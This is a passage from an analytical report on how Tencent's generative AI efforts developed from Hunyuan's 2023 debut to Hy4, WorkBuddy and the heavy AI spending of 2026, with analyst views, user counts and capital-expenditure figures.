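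Soon after Hunyuan's release, Citi set a target price of HK$496 for Tencent's shares, 67 per cent above the market price, according to Longport's *Quick Look at the Big Banks*. The bank argued that investors had not yet recognised the new model, which could help Tencent sell cloud and business services. Its case also relied on the resilience of Tencent's existing platforms and on advertising in Video Accounts.

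A month after Morningstar's analysts wrote that Tencent lagged in AI, Morningstar's *Tencent* (2023) called the shares "very undervalued" and estimated their fair value at HK$704, citing Video Accounts and lower costs. These views are consistent, because a company can be late with a chatbot and still have undervalued shares. The Buy ratings are therefore good evidence that Tencent could be late without serious harm to its business, which was part of Lau's commercial argument, but they are almost no evidence about whether it was late.

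The shares recovered slowly. UBS's table shows them still below the bank's original HK$460 target in November 2024 and above it by March 2025.

### Hunyuan's debut

Tencent presented Hunyuan on 7 September 2023 at a conference in Shenzhen. It said the model had more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a developer adjusts in training. The model was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. TechCentral pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, while Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion. Hunyuan was therefore fairly large, though a model's size is a poor guide to its quality.

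Tencent also said Hunyuan was better than ChatGPT at writing texts thousands of words long and at some mathematical problems, and that it "hallucinated", or stated false things as fact, 30 per cent less than Llama 2. Tencent selected these strengths, and they don't show how Hunyuan compared with Ernie Bot or Qwen, the models Tencent was supposed to be trailing. In late October Tencent said a newer version beat GPT-3.5 in Chinese (TechNode, 2023). GPT-3.5 was the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-4, seven months earlier.

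Tencent had more to show in its own products. More than 50 of them used Hunyuan at the launch, and more than 180 by late October, including Tencent Meeting, the workplace messaging app WeCom and the advertising services. This was consistent with Ma's emphasis in May on use cases. These counts don't show how many people used the new features or how good the features were.

Liu Dingding, a technology analyst in Beijing, thought this was deliberate. He told Global Times (*Tencent launches large language model ‘Hunyuan’ amid global generative AI frenzy*, 2023) that other companies had started with general-purpose models, while Tencent had started with businesses because it believed a model could better show its value there. Tencent gave no timetable for individual users. TechNode reported that Tencent got clearance for a public chatbot within days of Hunyuan's debut, but it didn't launch its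 app, Yuanbao, until the following May, so regulation cannot explain much of the wait.

### From catching up to a leaking boat

Ma soon conceded that Tencent had been behind. At the company's annual staff gathering in a Shenzhen stadium in January 2024, he said, "We can finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies." He added that Tencent was not the leader, but "at least we are not too behind". These statements are better sourced than his light-bulb remark, because the Chinese outlet Jiemian published parts of the speech and a person with direct knowledge of it confirmed the contents to Reuters, whose report appeared in BusinessLIVE.

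He was harder on the games division, which he said had been resting on its laurels while competitors produced hits. On AI he kept to his 2023 position that Tencent should work Hunyuan into its existing businesses to make them more efficient, and not hurry to turn AI into products. His reason was that he didn't expect a massive "AI-native" application, one built around AI from the start, within the next one or two years.

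That forecast looks wrong in hindsight. By March 2026, two months after the longer of the two periods he gave had ended, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users.

Tencent's confidence in its own model didn't last either. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that anyone could download and run, and Tencent added it to Yuanbao alongside Hunyuan. It also added DeepSeek's technology to WeChat, according to Parameter. This made sense for a company that believed its advantage lay in its users and apps, since it could give people a better chatbot at once. But after spending more than two years on its own model, Tencent was now relying on one from a much smaller company.

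Yuanbao was still using DeepSeek in May 2026, when Bloomberg's *Tencent’s revenue miss heightens pressure for faster AI payoff* reported that this set Tencent apart from the other large Chinese internet companies. Analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura, led by Jialong Shi, called the partnership "an important fallback option" in case Tencent's own model never became one of the best. Hy3, a major upgrade that Tencent released in April, trailed the models of DeepSeek and another start-up, Moonshot, in coding and in its handling of language. Bloomberg put Tencent behind ByteDance and Alibaba in users and model quality. Tencent had lost about US$160 billion, or 23 per cent of its market value, since the start of the year.

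Ma said at a meeting that same month that Tencent had thought it was aboard the boat, then found that the boat was leaking. He had indeed told staff in January 2024 that the company was at last keeping up. At the later meeting, he still rejected the idea of rushing into something because others had.

### The rival that hardly figured in 2023

| Chatbot | Company | Monthly users, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
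| Doubao | ByteDance | about 345 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | about 166 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | about 57 million |

According to Parameter, Yuanbao had 32 million monthly users in September 2025, about 25 million more than six months earlier. That made it third in China behind Doubao and DeepSeek. It still had only a sixth of Doubao's users, although Tencent owned WeChat, which nearly everyone in China already used.

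ByteDance hardly appeared in the comparisons of 2023. Deng and Jiang contrasted Ma with the heads of Baidu and Alibaba, and Bloomberg named Baidu and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, as the early leaders. Morningstar mentioned ByteDance only as a company that, like Tencent, would probably join in later. This may be partly because ByteDance was privately owned, and stock analysts compare companies whose shares their clients can buy. Morningstar was explicitly choosing winners among the companies it covered. ByteDance also hadn't shown a chatbot when most of these comparisons appeared.

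Both sides of the 2023 argument were partly wrong. The analysts who worried about Tencent were right that it would trail, but they were watching Baidu, which did not become the main rival despite its early start. Morningstar's forecast that the first movers would lose their lead came true for Baidu but much less so for Alibaba. Ma was right that an early delay of a month or two would not be decisive, since ByteDance presented Doubao five months after Ernie Bot and overtook it. But ByteDance released a public app in August 2023 and kept working on it, whereas Tencent had no stand-alone app until May 2024. The nine months between those releases are a better measure of Tencent's delay than its lag behind Baidu's slide presentation in March 2023.

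### "A long-term game"

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, answered the critics at a company conference on 5 June 2026. He called AI "a long-term game" and said its second half had only just begun, according to Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*. He compared AI to personal computers in the 1970s. He thought ChatGPT and Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, would not be the only great successes, and that whole markets were still unfilled, such as AI for robots and other physical machines.

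Yao's comparison supports his case, because most of the companies that sold personal computers in the 1970s were not leading the market 20 years later. But his argument is about the future and doesn't show that Tencent had done well in the first half, nor did Yao claim that it had. He said detours and setbacks were normal in the early years, and that the second half would require honesty about shortcomings and patience in correcting them.

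His description of the work on Hy3 suggests that much needed correcting. Zheng and Liao, in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, reported that Tencent had rebuilt the model's entire training infrastructure, both for pre-training, in which a model learns from a mass of text, and for reinforcement learning, in which it improves through rewards for good results. Tencent had also overhauled its data and evaluation methods. In 2023 Ma had prioritized solid groundwork over an early launch. Three years later his chief scientist was replacing much of it, so the time Tencent had taken had not produced a lasting foundation.

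Yao also criticised Chinese companies for chasing places on leaderboards, and said that practical usefulness mattered more than "gaming the rankings".

### Hy4 and WorkBuddy

Tencent's position changed quickly in the autumn. When Tencent (2026) released Hy4 on 4 November, it described the model as one of the world's leading open-source models, which other people can download and run themselves. Two weeks later, Tencent said in its third-quarter results announcement that Hy4 had reached the level of the top Chinese models. Despite Yao's remarks about rankings, the company cited Hy4's first place among Chinese models on 6 November on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that compares models on tasks, using measures that include success rate and user satisfaction. By this ranking, Tencent had caught up with its Chinese competitors three years and two months after Hunyuan's debut.

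By then, Tencent's most successful AI product was WorkBuddy, an agent for office work rather than a chatbot. An agent carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. In early November, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, who together consumed more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Tencent believes this makes it the most heavily used AI product in China.

The claim is based on the number of tokens consumed rather than the number of users. The figures imply around 10 million tokens per user per day, far more than anybody could read. An agent consumes this many because it reads files, writes plans and checks its own work many times during one task. A chatbot such as Doubao can have many more users and still consume fewer tokens. Token counts are therefore a reasonable measure of how much work people give an AI product, but a poor measure of how many people have adopted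 it.

Tencent was also testing an assistant called Xiaowei inside WeChat. *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 智东西, put its daily users at 30 million. That is a large number for a product in limited testing, but only about 2 per cent of WeChat's 1,449 million monthly accounts. Tencent was connecting Xiaowei to mini programs and WeChat's shops so that it could help people buy things. This is the closest Tencent has come so far to testing the argument that it can arrive late and win through WeChat.

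### What catching up cost

Tencent's spending had already risen steeply before 2026. Capital expenditure averaged about RMB23 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025, more than five times the figure for the first quarter of 2023. In March 2025 Tencent said capital expenditure for the year would be a low-teens percentage of revenue, an amount Fortune (2025) put at more than US$10 billion. It spent RMB59.6 billion in the first nine months, or 10.7 per cent of revenue, slightly below the plan. Yet in May 2026 Bloomberg still described Tencent's AI spending as among the most conservative of the large Chinese companies.

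| Quarter | Capital expenditure (RMB billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 4.4 | 3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.0 | 7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

The last figure is 527 per cent higher than a year earlier, which exaggerates the change somewhat because spending in the third quarter of 2025 was unusually low. Tencent spent three and a half times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had averaged in the first two quarters of 2025, and more than 18 times as much as in the quarter before Ma told shareholders there was no hurry. Most of the 2026 increase went into AI infrastructure, according to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*.

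The effect on profit is easier to isolate because Tencent reports it. Adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was RMB68.1 billion, down 6 per cent from a year earlier. Without the new AI products, chiefly Hy, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, Xiaowei and the programming tool CodeBuddy, it would have been RMB83.3 billion, up 8 per cent on the same basis. These products therefore cost Tencent RMB15.2 billion in the quarter, net of any revenue they earned. The growth rates in the same announcement imply a cost of roughly RMB10 billion in the previous quarter and between RMB4 billion and RMB5 billion a year earlier.

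This leaves out most of what Tencent had just spent on servers, because a company deducts a machine's price from profit over the years it is in use. The cash figures show more of the strain. In its 2025 results, Tencent had said that its "highly resilient and cash-generative core businesses" would pay for its growing investment in AI. In the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus RMB69.1 billion. It would have been positive without about RMB86 billion of advance payments for computing power. Over twelve months, Tencent went from RMB102.4 billion of net cash to RMB13.7 billion of net debt.

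Some of the spending was already bringing in money. Cloud revenue rose 35 per cent, and Ma told analysts that WorkBuddy and the assignment of more computing power to customers who rent chips or models had both helped to improve the cloud business's gross margin. Advertising revenue rose 19 per cent, helped by AI that chooses and places advertisements, but its gross margin fell from 57 to 52 per cent, partly because of the cost of running that AI.

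Lau said that WorkBuddy's revenue would exceed US$500 million a year if it continued at the rate of the previous seven days. That is about RMB850 million a quarter, more than twice what Tencent Meeting earns, but small compared with the new AI products' combined quarterly loss of RMB15.2 billion.
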